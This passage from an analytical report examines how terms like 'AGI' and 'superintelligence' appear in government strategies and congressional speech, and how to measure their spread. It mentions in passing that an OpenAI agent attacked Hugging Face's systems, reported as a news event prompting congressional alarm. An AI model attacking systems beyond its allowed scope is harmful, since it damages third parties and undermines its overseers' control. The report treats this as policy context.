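| US national security memorandum on AI, October 2024 | 0 | "frontier AI model": a general-purpose system near the cutting edge | none | unnamed competitors | test at least two frontier models within 180 days; no new money |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | 0 up to page 6; later pages not examined | none up to page 6 | none up to page 6 | China | gather intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects; no deadline |
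| US order on advanced AI, June 2026 | 0 | "covered frontier model": a model above a threshold of cyber capability | none | unnamed adversaries; criminals | set up classified benchmarking within 60 days; no new money |
| US National Security Strategy, 2025 | not examined | – | – | – | – |
| US National Defense Strategy, 2026 | not examined | – | – | – | – |
| US intelligence threat assessments, 2025 and 2026 | not examined | – | – | – | – |
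| UK AI Opportunities Action Plan, 2025 | not examined | – | – | – | – |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | not examined | – | – | – | – |
| China's AI development plan, 2017 | not examined | – | – | – | – |

The zeros therefore don't show that American strategy documents omit AGI, because the unexamined ones include those most likely to discuss threats. The two threat assessments are especially useful for comparison because the intelligence agencies write one every year on the same subject. An analyst who examines the remaining documents should search the Chinese plan in Chinese, since the usual Chinese phrase for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI. The EU entry is a law, so a lack of references to AGI would mean less there than in a strategy.

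The examined texts discuss future AI extensively. The 2024 memorandum uses "frontier AI" ten times, "general-purpose" six times and "powerful AI" four times. The Action Plan comes closest to expressing concern about rival AGI projects in a single item, which calls for the intelligence agencies and others to gather and share intelligence on "foreign frontier AI projects" that could affect national security. The item is in a section on getting government and industry to adopt AI, so a reader looking under export controls or defence could easily miss it.

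The definition of "frontier" also changed between 2024 and 2026. The 2024 memorandum defines a frontier model as one that performs near the cutting edge on "widely accepted publicly available benchmarks" or similar assessments. By that definition the best models are always frontier models, even if they are harmless. The 2026 order calls for a threshold of cyber capability above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", so any number of models could qualify, including none. The newer definition depends more directly on danger, but outsiders can't check how anyone applies it because the benchmarking process is classified.

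### The June 2026 order

Executive Order 14409 is a good test of whether a document can express new security concerns without AGI vocabulary. It contains none of the core terms, but the "new national security considerations" in its opening section lead to quite specific instructions.

The president's order gave the Treasury until 2 July 2026, 30 days after signing, to form a clearinghouse with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. Officials had until 1 August to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides which models count as covered frontier models and so fall under the order's 30-day voluntary sharing scheme. Budget officials are to determine whether existing grant programmes have money for AI tools that detect vulnerabilities. The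 attorney general is to prioritise cases against people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers.

So the order clearly expresses a security concern. It is harder to establish whether the concern is new, because governments tend to describe things as new. The 2024 memorandum had already given the NSA 120 days to develop classified tests of how far AI models could assist offensive cyber operations, and the Action Plan has a section on evaluating national security risks in frontier models. Worry about AI-assisted hacking was therefore at least 19 months old when the order appeared, and it had continued through a change of president.

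The new parts are the threshold, the period of early access and the NSA's central role. In 2024 developers dealt mainly with the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department office that ran voluntary, unclassified tests while the NSA ran classified ones. In 2026 an intelligence agency decides which models matter most. This looks like a real increase in concern, even though the order rules out mandatory licensing and begins with a refusal to "stifle" innovation.

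The order therefore passes the test, and the missing term isn't a sign of indifference. But the order, however urgent, isn't evidence that its drafters expect AGI or that the White House had started to believe in it. An official who thought AGI impossible could still sign the order, since a program that is very good at breaking into banks would be reason enough.

### What an omission means

A missing term has many possible explanations. The drafters may never have considered AGI, or they may have thought it too distant or too vague. Two agencies may have left it out because they disagreed about how to define it. Officials may have avoided it so as not to alarm the public or provoke a rival, or they may have put it in a part that the public can't read. The 2024 memorandum has a classified annex on "additional sensitive national security issues", including how to counter adversaries' use of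 AI, so the zero in the table covers only the public text.

Because so many explanations fit, an omission is usually weak evidence. Take two invented probabilities. Officials who expect AGI soon would leave the term out of a public strategy 70% of the time, because of all the reasons for discretion. Officials who don't expect it would leave it out 95% of the time. An analyst who began at 50% and then read a strategy without the term should revise her estimate to:

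0.70 / (0.70 + 0.95) ≈ 42%

That is only a small change. The omission would be stronger evidence in a document where officials who expected AGI would almost certainly have used the term, such as a strategy explicitly about the long-term future of AI.

Other passages in the same document can narrow the explanations for why it doesn't use the term AGI. The 2024 memorandum ordered tests for autonomous misbehaviour and for models that automate the development of other models. People who worry about AGI were already raising both concerns, so its drafters had probably come across the idea. They probably preferred to name capabilities that a laboratory could test. The evidence doesn't show whether they also thought AGI was near.

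A deleted term is generally more informative than one that never appeared, because someone had to remove it. If "AGI" appears in one edition of a strategy and is missing from the same paragraph in the next, the analyst knows that the drafters considered the term, but not why they removed it. They may have become less worried, found a more precise word or, since Executive Order 14434, followed instructions on terminology. Drafts with tracked changes would be the best evidence, but governments rarely release them soon. Without them, the analyst can compare the strategy with speeches that its signatories gave in the same month. If they talk freely about AGI in the speeches but leave it out of the document, the omission is probably deliberate.

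### The Athens study

Koundouri and colleagues, mainly at the Athens University of Economics and Business, assessed how official AI policy was preparing for AGI. They examined official documents from 11 countries and the European Union, along with texts from international organisations, and reported that none addressed AGI or used the term. The result is striking, but it covers only these documents, which are a narrower set than the word "policy" suggests.

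The sample mixes strategies with laws, bills, guidelines and codes of ethics. For the United States, it consists of two April 2025 memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget, one on how federal agencies use AI and one on how they buy it. Even an official who was very worried about AGI would have had little reason to mention it in either. The sample omits the 2024 national security memorandum, which had been public for months by then. That memorandum doesn't use the term either, so including it wouldn't have changed the result, but it would have made the result more informative.

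The methods also make the absence difficult to check. Koundouri and colleagues measured ten keywords, such as "risk", "safe", "privacy" and "ethic", as shares of each document's words, but AGI was not one of them. They describe no separate search for AGI or its synonyms, and they concede that they had no consistent operational definition of it. They might therefore have counted a text about "strong AI", an older name for much the same idea, as not mentioning AGI. For Japan's AI bill, the appendix cites a newspaper article and a blog post instead of the bill. Russia is in the sample but missing from the table of keyword frequencies.

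Even the word frequencies are a less reliable measure of each country's concerns than they seem. "Risk" makes up 0.742% of the words for the United Kingdom and 0.046% for China, a 16-fold difference, but the word probably appears only once in the Chinese text. Every figure in China's row is close to a multiple of 0.046%, the share that a single occurrence would have in a text of about 2,200 words. A second mention of "risk" would have doubled China's figure. The appendix lists four Chinese regulations, but a total of 2,200 words suggests that the count covers only one of them.

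The paper suggests that lawmakers may have left the term out because they believe existing laws are adequate for AGI, or because they think special laws will be necessary only once somebody has built it. Either could be true, but many of these texts had narrower purposes, such as regulating chatbots or protecting personal data, and their drafters may have had no view of AGI. Official AI documents from a dozen jurisdictions did not use the term as late as spring 2025. That finding is useful as a rough baseline for later editions, provided that the next analyst compares similar kinds of documents.

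### Larger comparisons by computer

Other researchers have compared more documents using more automated methods, though they weren't looking for AGI. For a 2023 report published by the Stimson Center, J.P. Singh, Amarda Shehu and their doctoral students studied the AI plans of 54 countries and related papers from ministries, commissions and advisory bodies, 213 documents in all. They ran a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, under several settings to check that the groups were stable.

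The study found clusters of countries with similar plans, including the European Union, East Asia, a Latin American group in which Spain was prominent, and a group under British influence. American and Chinese policies gave the most detail on basic research, and European policies on data governance and ethics. The differences between countries were clearer in the 54 national plans than in the full set of 213. An analyst who picks only the headline plans will therefore see clearer differences between countries than one who includes the working papers, which is another reason to fix the list of documents in advance.

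Singh and colleagues call the national plans "performative" because they were partly declarations to the international community. A government might therefore mention AGI to look ambitious, or leave it out to look responsible, regardless of what its officials expect.

*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) examines whether the parts of a national AI strategy fit together. It maps the links between a strategy's objectives, its methods for thinking about the future (such as scenarios or expert panels) and its policy instruments (such as funding and regulation). The most coherent strategies tied economic competitiveness to strong funding for innovation. A common weakness was an ethical aim without regulation to match. A similar check would suit AGI language, because a strategy that mentions AGI in its scenarios but attaches no policy instrument to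 it has probably not made AGI a priority. The paper gives its sample size only as "15-20" strategies, so nobody could repeat the study exactly.

Mazarr and Agachi surveyed existing AI strategy documents for RAND with AGI and superintelligence in mind. They used the survey to develop six archetypal strategies that the United States might adopt, not to measure how often governments use the terms.

### What topic models miss

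The usual topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. The probability of finding a given word in a document is:

p(word | document) = Σₖ p(topic *k* | document) × p(word | topic *k*)

The program adjusts both sets of probabilities until they account well for the words in the collection. Common words dominate this process, so a rare word barely affects the result.

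In a hypothetical collection of 213 documents with 15,000 words each, or about 3.2 million words in total, "superintelligence" appears 12 times, all in one document. A topic that accounts for a tenth of the collection covers about 320,000 words. Even if the topic model assigns all 12 uses to that topic, the word's probability within it is 12 / 320,000, or about 0.004%. A word like "data" might have a probability of 1%, more than 250 times as high. Researchers usually name a topic after reading its top 10 or 20 words, so they would call this one "data governance" or "security" and never see "superintelligence".

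AGI terms may be lost before the model is even run. Analysts often delete words that occur in only a few documents, which would remove "superintelligence" completely. They may also delete "artificial" and "intelligence", since both are everywhere in a collection about AI. LDA normally works with single words and ignores their order, so only "general" would remain from "artificial general intelligence", and it would be counted as the same word as the "general" in "attorney general" and "general public".

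Joining the phrase into a single unit before the analysis prevents that last error but doesn't make the term more common. Adding documents won't help much if the term is just as rare in them. A more serious problem is that a topic model weighs passages by length, while the most important sentence in a strategy may be a single one that gives an agency a deadline. A plain search for AGI terms takes seconds and finds every exact match. A topic model is better used afterwards, to find long passages about future risks that contain none of the search terms, which someone can then read.

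## Measuring whether the language spreads and lasts

On 2 December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, called AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor and demanded a ban on superintelligence, as Phillips (2026) reported in *Call Me A Radical*. He had already announced legislation to ban it on 3 September, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His December speech therefore increases the number of times the term is used without increasing the number of speakers who use it.

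The total number of AGI mentions can grow because the same few people use the term more, because new people pick it up, or because it reaches committees that seldom deal with technology. Any of that growth may also vanish once the news behind it gets old. To know whether AGI language has spread, an analyst needs to measure each of these separately.

### Four patterns and their measures

The table compares the six months before an event with the period after it. All the numbers are invented.

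| Pattern | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| More use by the same speakers | hits from members who used a term before the event | 60 | 84 |
| Adoption by new speakers | first-time users, out of members who spoke about AI and had never used a term | 6 of 150 (4%) | 18 of 200 (9%) |
| Movement into other committees | non-technology committees where a member used a term | 3 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
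| Persistence | new users who use a term again four to six months later, out of those who still speak about AI | – | 5 of 15 (33%) |

Suppose the 18 newcomers produced 36 hits. With 24 extra hits from established users, the total then doubled from 60 to 120, and adoption accounts for 60% of the growth. But only a third of the newcomers who still talked about AI kept using the term, so most of them may have used it only briefly.

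Whether a member counts as a first-time user depends on how far back the analyst looks. If she checks only the previous six months, Krishnamoorthi, who used "AGI" six times in June 2025, could appear as a new adopter in September 2026. Checking two or three years of earlier records would prevent most such mistakes. A program could also record 100 adoptions when one aide writes "superintelligence" into a letter that 100 members sign. It is better to count signatures separately and reserve "adoption" for words that a member spoke or published alone.

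Members who sit on more than one committee can also carry vocabulary between them. If someone on both the science and agriculture committees says "AGI" in an agriculture hearing, the agriculture committee counts as a new venue even if nobody else there has taken an interest. To check for this, the analyst can count how many of the members using the term in each new venue have no seat on a technology committee. She should fix the list of technology committees in advance and count only members' words.

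The persistence measure starts several months after the event to avoid counting the tail of the original burst. It also excludes members who have stopped talking about AI, so it measures only the vocabulary of those who still do. The analyst should report separately how many members dropped the subject.

### Interrupted time series

These measures compare two periods, which can mislead if the language was already spreading. An interrupted time series accounts for this by estimating where the series was heading before the event. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) explain the method in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, using Italy's January 2005 ban on smoking in public places as an example. They fitted a line to monthly hospital admissions for acute coronary events and found about 11% fewer admissions after the ban than the earlier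 trend predicted.

For AGI terms the steps are:

1. Plot the monthly rate of use, and fit a straight line to the months before the event. This gives the level and the slope before.
2. Extend the line past the event, as an estimate of what would have happened without it.
3. Measure the jump, which is the gap between the extended line and the actual series at the time of the event.
4. Measure the slope afterwards, to find out whether the gap grows, stays or closes.

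A regression does all four at once:

*Y* = β₀ + β₁*T* + β₂*X* + β₃*TX*

*Y* is the rate of use, *T* is the number of months from the event (negative before it), and *X* is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. So β₀ is the level the old trend had reached at the event, β₁ is the slope before it, β₂ is the jump at the event, and β₃ is the change in slope. If *T* is counted from the start of the study, as Lopez Bernal and colleagues do, β₂ equals the jump only if the slope doesn't change. *Emotional and cognitive changes surrounding online depression identity claims* applies the same equation to people's word choice. It numbers the weeks from −52 to 52, with the event at zero.

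In an invented example, the rate of use rises by one hit per million words each month and would have reached 20 in the month of the event. Instead it jumps to 50, then falls by 5 a month, so β₂ is 30 and β₃ is −6. After five months the rate is 25, the same as the old trend would have given, so the effect has gone. Someone who compared the average for the year before the event (13.5) with the average for the six months from the event (37.5) would report that use had nearly tripled.

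Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise researchers to decide whether they expect a lasting jump, a temporary jump or a change of slope before they look at the outcome, because choosing the shape that fits best makes it easier to mistake random noise for an effect. For a burst of news, a temporary jump is the natural expectation. They also warn about changes in how the data are recorded, especially around the date of the event. Executive Order 14434 is a bad case of this, since it changed the executive branch's word for AI three weeks after the alarm of September 2026 began.

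A comparison series helps remove influences unrelated to the event. It should be a series that the event didn't affect but that the calendar affects in the same way. *Impact of legislative reform on coercive measure use*, a study of a legal change in psychiatry, compared Stockholm's services for children and adolescents with those for young adults in the same region and with Finnish services for the young. For AGI terms, the comparison could be "quantum computing" in the same hearings. If AGI terms jump by 30 per million and "quantum computing" jumps by 10 because committees have returned from recess and resumed technology hearings, the best estimate of the event's effect is 20 per million. AGI terms in the British Parliament would make a worse comparison, because British politicians read about the same events, and subtracting their reaction would remove part of the effect.

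Comparing AGI language with an unrelated term such as "quantum computing" cannot separate the effects of two AI events that happen at about the same time. If a hack and a resignation, both shocking and both related to AI, happened in the same week, neither would change how often "quantum computing" is used, so we could not tell from the comparison which one had affected AGI language.

### Novelty, transience and resonance

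A time series tracks terms that the analyst chose in advance. *Individuals, Institutions, and Innovation in the Debates of the French Revolution* (Barron, Huang and colleagues, 2017) instead measures whether a speech breaks with earlier speeches and whether later speeches keep to the new pattern. It covers 44,913 speeches from France's first revolutionary parliament, given between July 1789 and September 1791.

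First, a topic model describes each speech as a mixture of 100 topics. The distance between two speeches is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how surprising the first mixture is to someone who expects the second:

distance(*s* from *r*) = Σᵢ *s*ᵢ × log₂(*s*ᵢ / *r*ᵢ)

Here *s*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ are the shares of topic *i* in the two speeches. If one speech is 80% about AI risk and 20% about budgets, and an earlier one had the reverse split, the distance is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. Two speeches with the same topic shares have a distance of zero.

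A speech's novelty is its average distance from a fixed number of earlier speeches. Its transience is its average distance from the same number of later ones, and its resonance is novelty minus transience. Suppose a member's speech has a novelty of 0.9. If its transience is 0.4, its resonance is 0.5, which means the debate moved towards it. If its transience is also 0.9, its resonance is zero, because the later speeches were no closer to it than the earlier ones were.

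In the French debates, more novel speeches had higher resonance on average, though this held only over about a day of debate. Robespierre's speeches were both novel and highly resonant. Conservatives such as the Abbé Maury said little that was new, yet later speeches stayed unusually close to theirs, so a speaker can also influence a debate by keeping it from changing. A member of Congress who answers every question about superintelligence with one about China could have the same effect.

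A speech can succeed and still have low resonance. From about the end of October 1790, committees began to bring proposals that the assembly passed with little or no discussion. The speeches presenting these proposals were very novel, but the debate then moved on, so their resonance was lower than their novelty predicted. If a committee chair introduced an AGI bill and the House passed it without debate, her low resonance would make her look ineffective.

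The method has two drawbacks for studying AGI language. First, rare terms barely affect topic models, so the mixtures would reflect broad subjects such as cybersecurity. Running the model only on passages about AI would help, since the topics might then separate loss of control from competition with China. Second, a speech can have high resonance without influencing anybody. The first member to speak after a frightening news story will seem to have led the debate, because everyone after her is reacting to the same story. Barron and colleagues claim only to track patterns of words, not ideas. An analyst could compare each speech with others from the same day, which would at least show whether one member stood out.

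### The alarm of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X, as quoted in Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The warning contained one of the search terms. It also came close to a timeline claim, because Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. The post had more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

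Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that by 11 September dozens of members, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Much of this happened on 9 September, when Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed a special session of Congress on AI. Ro Khanna called for a new federal agency, and Senator Chris Van Hollen for urgent talks with China. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said on television that "this is scary stuff". *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, describes all of these.

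Some of the proposals predated Coxon's post. Sanders had announced his ban five days earlier. Ted Lieu and Bill Foster had gone to Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, the week before the post to discuss a select committee on AI. Amy Klobuchar was already working on a bill about nuclear and biological threats, which Cruz now hoped to advance. Part of the surge in proposals was therefore increased publicity for existing ones, and dating each proposal by its first news report would overstate the post's effect.

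Alarm about AI also spread much further than the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence". Solender's article, the Wall Street Journal report and an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*, together quote twelve named members of Congress. Sanders is the only one whose quoted words include either term. The others said "AI" or spoke of acting urgently. Some of them may have used the terms elsewhere, but reporters choose dramatic quotations and would be unlikely to cut "superintelligence", so the result probably doesn't understate its use by much.

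The most powerful Republicans resisted. Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN on 13 September that if Congress rushed to regulate in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". He suggested that members meet with AI executives instead. President Trump wrote the next day that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Johnson's warning about China is also threat language, so a simple count of threat words would group it with the calls for action he was rejecting.

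Support for a proposal was also weaker evidence of belief than it appeared. Solender quotes an anonymous senior committee Democrat who said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", but backed a select committee on AI because it would save other committees' staff from having to learn the subject.

On 16 September, 107 House Democrats asked Johnson to cancel the coming recess and hold votes on AI safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Action, not vacation*). He signalled the same day that the recess would go ahead. Sanders had also planned a private briefing for senators that day with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). A count of AGI language would miss anything senators said there, as it would miss what was said in Schumer's closed forums of 2023.

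Hearings are a poor source for the whole episode because of the congressional calendar. Congress was in recess when Coxon posted and did not return until 14 September. The House then had four working days before leaving for about seven weeks to campaign. Most of the reaction took place on X, on television and in letters, so an analyst who had only hearing transcripts could easily conclude that the House had barely noticed.

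### From October to early December

The Senate held at least one relevant hearing before the campaign took over. On 30 September, Kokotajlo warned the Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing each other towards superintelligence. Hawley, who chairs the subcommittee, had told OpenAI three weeks earlier that the subcommittee was investigating the hack. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that Coxon called for a slowdown in frontier development on 5 October, but he was speaking to a city council, so his testimony belongs to a different series.

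Lau and colleagues report that after Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which had more than two dozen members by the end of the month. Two of its three co-chairs, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran, had been talking about advanced AI well before September. Some incoming committee leaders lobbied against the select committee to protect their own jurisdictions.

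One member, Arizona Democrat Yassamin Ansari, looks like a new adopter of the term "superintelligence". *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that in November she called for a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence. At the informal gathering of April 2026, Rep. Min's office recorded her raising different worries, about the use of AI in the war with Iran, its energy consumption and the climate. She may have been endorsing a bill by its usual description, since her demand matches one that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had by then introduced. That bill would also pause the development of large models, and it would punish violators with up to 20 years in prison, according to Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026). Only a search of her earlier statements could confirm that she was new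 to the term.

Other AI stories competed for attention. Hearings in early December covered chips and espionage. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what lawmakers say they will investigate. Its four latest entries, dated 25 November to 1 December, concern Nvidia (twice), Google's dealings with schools, and surveillance technology at the Department of Homeland Security. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* reports that Zoe Lofgren, who is in line to chair the House science committee, named AI as a priority alongside quantum technology and fusion.

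Congress was still considering the subject in early December, though. Several AI bills and drafts, some of them bipartisan, were circulating in the Capitol, but WPXI reported that there was no clear consensus on what a final law might contain.

### Which patterns the evidence supports

The best evidence is of the same speakers using the language repeatedly, and most of it concerns Sanders. He called for a ban on superintelligence before the alarm, during it and twelve weeks later.

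New speakers clearly took up the subject. Few members had said anything that took AGI seriously when *What Washington Says About AGI* scored them, but in September dozens demanded action on AI within three days. There is little evidence that they adopted the terms themselves, though Ansari is the most likely case. Citing the 107 signatures as 107 adoptions of the terms would be a mistake.

There is little sign that the language is spreading to other committees. Kokotajlo used "superintelligence" before a panel that also oversees the census, but he was a witness, and his testimony doesn't show whether any senator repeated the term. Members of the House China committee, which isn't a technology committee either, used these terms 16 times in June 2025, so the language had spread beyond the specialist committees at least once before Coxon resigned.

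Concern about AI lasted until early December, as the new caucus and the bills show, but it is unclear whether the vocabulary lasted outside Sanders's circle. New warnings also kept appearing. Phillips recounts that two days before Sanders's floor speech, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay to his company's next model, and OpenAI's leaders called for limits on "how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Sanders might have given the speech without these warnings, but twelve weeks is too short to tell whether the language persists on its own or comes back after each new warning.

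A full count would need:

- members' posts, press releases, letters and television interviews as well as hearings and floor speeches, with a separate series for each
- at least two years of data before September 2026, to identify first-time users and estimate the earlier trend
- data up to the middle of 2027, including some months without a major incident or warning
- the same members throughout, with those who arrive in January 2027 in a group of their own, so that an election doesn't look like a change of vocabulary
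- codes that keep references to the Sanders–Casar bill apart from claims about superintelligence, and both apart from the executive branch's new label

The tracker by Hendrix and Jackson could supply some of the statements, with dates and links. But it collects plans for investigations, so it would overstate how much members talk about scandals.

### Incidents and stronger models

Even a perfect count would not show what caused the rise. Coxon's post was only one of several AI events that summer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its own agent was responsible, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). On 3 September OpenAI released Astra, a model that its president said might qualify as AGI. A lawmaker who followed these events had good reason both to worry more about AI and to say "superintelligence"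 more often, without either causing the other.

Real incidents and stronger models are the main confounder in any study of AGI language. They increase both the use of the language and concern, so the two will be correlated even if the words have no effect. Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend adding such events to the regression when measurements exist. That doesn't help much in September 2026 because the dates are too close. Astra came out on a Thursday and Coxon posted the following Tuesday, after the Labor Day weekend, with one working day between them.

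The timing of the reaction suggests that the post was the trigger. Congress had known about OpenAI's role in the hack for seven weeks, and had responded with some bills and a request to hear from AI executives, but without much panic. Then dozens of members spoke out within three days of Coxon's resignation. Even the July bills owed little to the hack. Senator Mark Warner introduced one on the day of OpenAI's admission, so he must have drafted it earlier. The other, the FRONTIER Act, came out of an existing draft of a broader AI bill, as Baeza Garcia (2026) explained in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

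But earlier warnings from prominent researchers, including Hinton, had not produced the same rush. Coxon's may have done so because the hack had made it believable, in which case neither would have been enough alone. The approaching election and the post's reach are other possible reasons, and we can't tell them apart from one episode. Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks questioned whether Coxon was coordinating with nonprofits, hinting that advocates had timed the warning for Congress's return. If so, the jump would also include remarks that members had already planned to make that month. Coxon says the decision to leave was his own.

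The hack may also have caused the warning, since Mint lists it among the things that changed Coxon's mind about his work. If it did, adjusting for the hack would remove part of the causal chain that ran through Coxon, while not adjusting for it would credit him with the whole chain.

The events members cited can help show what prompted their statements. The letters from Hawley and Blumenthal on 9 September were about the hack, and Jeffries described the breach when the House left town. For these members, the warning may mainly have been a chance to raise an incident they already knew about. A coder could record whether each statement that month mentioned Coxon, the hack, Astra or none of them. Members don't always know or say what prompted them to speak, but if most of those who had been silent until September cited only Coxon, it would be hard to argue that the hack alone had alarmed them.

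## Tracing how a phrase reached an official text

When a member of Congress mentions Coxon or the Hugging Face attack, the mention is a clue to what prompted the statement. Process tracing gathers more such clues about a single text. To find out how a phrase got into it, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Write down the suspected chain, naming each person and document that would have passed the phrase on.
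2. For every link, list the trace it should have left, such as an email, a citation, a draft or an entry in a visitor log.
3. Search for those traces, and for the ones that a rival chain would have left.

She should finish the list before she starts searching. Otherwise she can fit almost anything she finds into a plausible story, because people who work on AI policy attend the same events and read the same papers.

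### Four tests

Suppose that a defence ministry's strategy warns of an "intelligence cliff", and a researcher suspects that the minister's adviser took the phrase from a think tank's paper. Political scientists sort evidence for such a suspicion into four tests, according to what it would mean to find the evidence and what it would mean not to find it. The examples here are invented:

| Test | If the evidence turns up | If it doesn't | Example |
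|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | the suspicion gains a little | it loses a little | the adviser once spoke at the think tank |
| Hoop | the suspicion survives, but so may its rivals | it fails | the paper existed before the first draft with the phrase |
| Smoking gun | the suspicion is almost certainly right | it loses a little | an email in which the adviser tells a colleague to use the paper's "cliff" line |
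| Doubly decisive | the suspicion is right and its rivals fail | it fails | a complete drafting history shows the adviser pasting the phrase from the paper |

People often read too much into a passed hoop test. Every paper published before the first draft passes the date test, including hundreds that nobody in the ministry opened.

The same evidence can also count as a different test in a different archive. The lack of an email means little if the adviser usually settles things by phone, but it is strong evidence against the claim if the ministry has released all its messages and the adviser did everything in writing. In that case, searching for the email is close to a doubly decisive test. The four tests are regions on a scale, which likelihood ratios express in numbers.

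### Finding shared wording

Text-reuse detection searches automatically for one kind of trace, a run of words that two documents share. It can compare a bill with every earlier bill, or a strategy with thousands of pages of testimony and advocacy papers.

A typical program first converts the text to lowercase and removes punctuation, page headers and line numbers. It then splits each document into overlapping sequences of a fixed length, such as five words, so a 100-word passage yields 96 sequences. When two documents share sequences that are rare elsewhere, the program aligns the passages word by word. It adds points for each matching word and deducts points for each word changed, added or removed.

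The alignment matters because editors seldom leave a sentence unchanged. Changing one word in the middle of that passage breaks five of the 96 sequences, and changing every fifth word breaks them all. For example, one 2025 text about a Pentagon committee requires it to "assess the technological, operational, and doctrinal trajectory of adversaries of the United States". A later text from the same year inserts "possible" before "technological" and makes "trajectory" plural. The longest run of words the two versions share is "of adversaries of the United States", which must occur in many defence bills. But if a match earns two points and any difference costs one, the alignment scores 12 × 2 − 2 = 22 out of a possible 26, which is high enough to flag the pair.

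Simpler tools miss pairs of passages whose wording differs. The tracking site behind Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 2604* (2025), for example, finds sections of one bill inside others only if they match word for word.

Shared wording can also mislead. Bills are full of stock phrases, such as the provision that a report may include a classified annex, so the program should give little weight to very common word sequences. Two documents may also match because both copied from a third. Dates help show which document copied the other, but a document may be published months after it was first drafted. In agency documents since September 2026, the researcher has to change "SI" back to "AI" before comparing the text.

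Even a word-for-word match shows only how a phrase reached an official text, not why someone used it. Suppose a Senate aide pastes a paragraph about AGI from an advocacy group's paper into a bill. The paper may have persuaded her, but she may just as easily have needed text before a deadline, or her senator may have wanted the group's endorsement. The wording would be identical in each case, so evidence of motive has to come from elsewhere, such as what she told colleagues or what the senator gave up to keep the paragraph in.

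### A Pentagon committee loses "AGI" from its name

On 31 July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced *S. 2604* (U.S. Congress, 2025). The bill directed the Secretary of Defense to set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" of senior Pentagon officials. On 18 December the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 became law, creating an "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee" with much the same members. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the provision in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (AGORA, 2025).

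| | S. 2604 | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy for systems beyond today's | – | a new duty, covering systems that "approach or achieve" AGI |
| Technical trajectory | technologies that would support AGI | technologies that could enable AGI |
| Adversaries' trajectory | towards achieving AGI | in using AI, including any pursuit of AGI |
| Military effects | applications and implications of AGI | effects of "advanced or general purpose" AI |
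| Adoption strategy | for AGI | for "advanced or general purpose" AI |
| Threats | adversaries' use of AGI | adversaries' use of advanced AI, including AGI |
| Definition of AGI | yes | none |

All five duties in the bill mention AGI. In the act, three of them still do, as does the new one. The two that no longer mention it deal most directly with the Pentagon's own use of the technology, where "general purpose" AI could include chatbots that soldiers already have. The full term appears ten times in the bill's operative text, counting the heading, and four times in section 1535. The bill would also have required the adoption strategy to consider loans, loan guarantees and purchase commitments. The act requires only "broad resource requirements", though it adds an assessment of how humans could override the systems.

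Summaries of the act blur these differences. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* put AGI back in the headline. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the section without mentioning AGI. A researcher who compared the bill with the DefenseScoop article would overestimate how much of the bill's AGI language reached the act, and one who used the Congressional Research Service report would underestimate it.

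The bill and the act clearly derive from a common earlier text. They set the same three dates: 1 April 2026 for creating the committee, 31 January 2027 for its report and 31 December 2027 for its end. They also list agentic algorithms, neuromorphic computing and cognitive science in the same order. Both define "innovation ecosystem" in the same 39 words, although that is weaker evidence because the drafters may have taken the definition from an older law.

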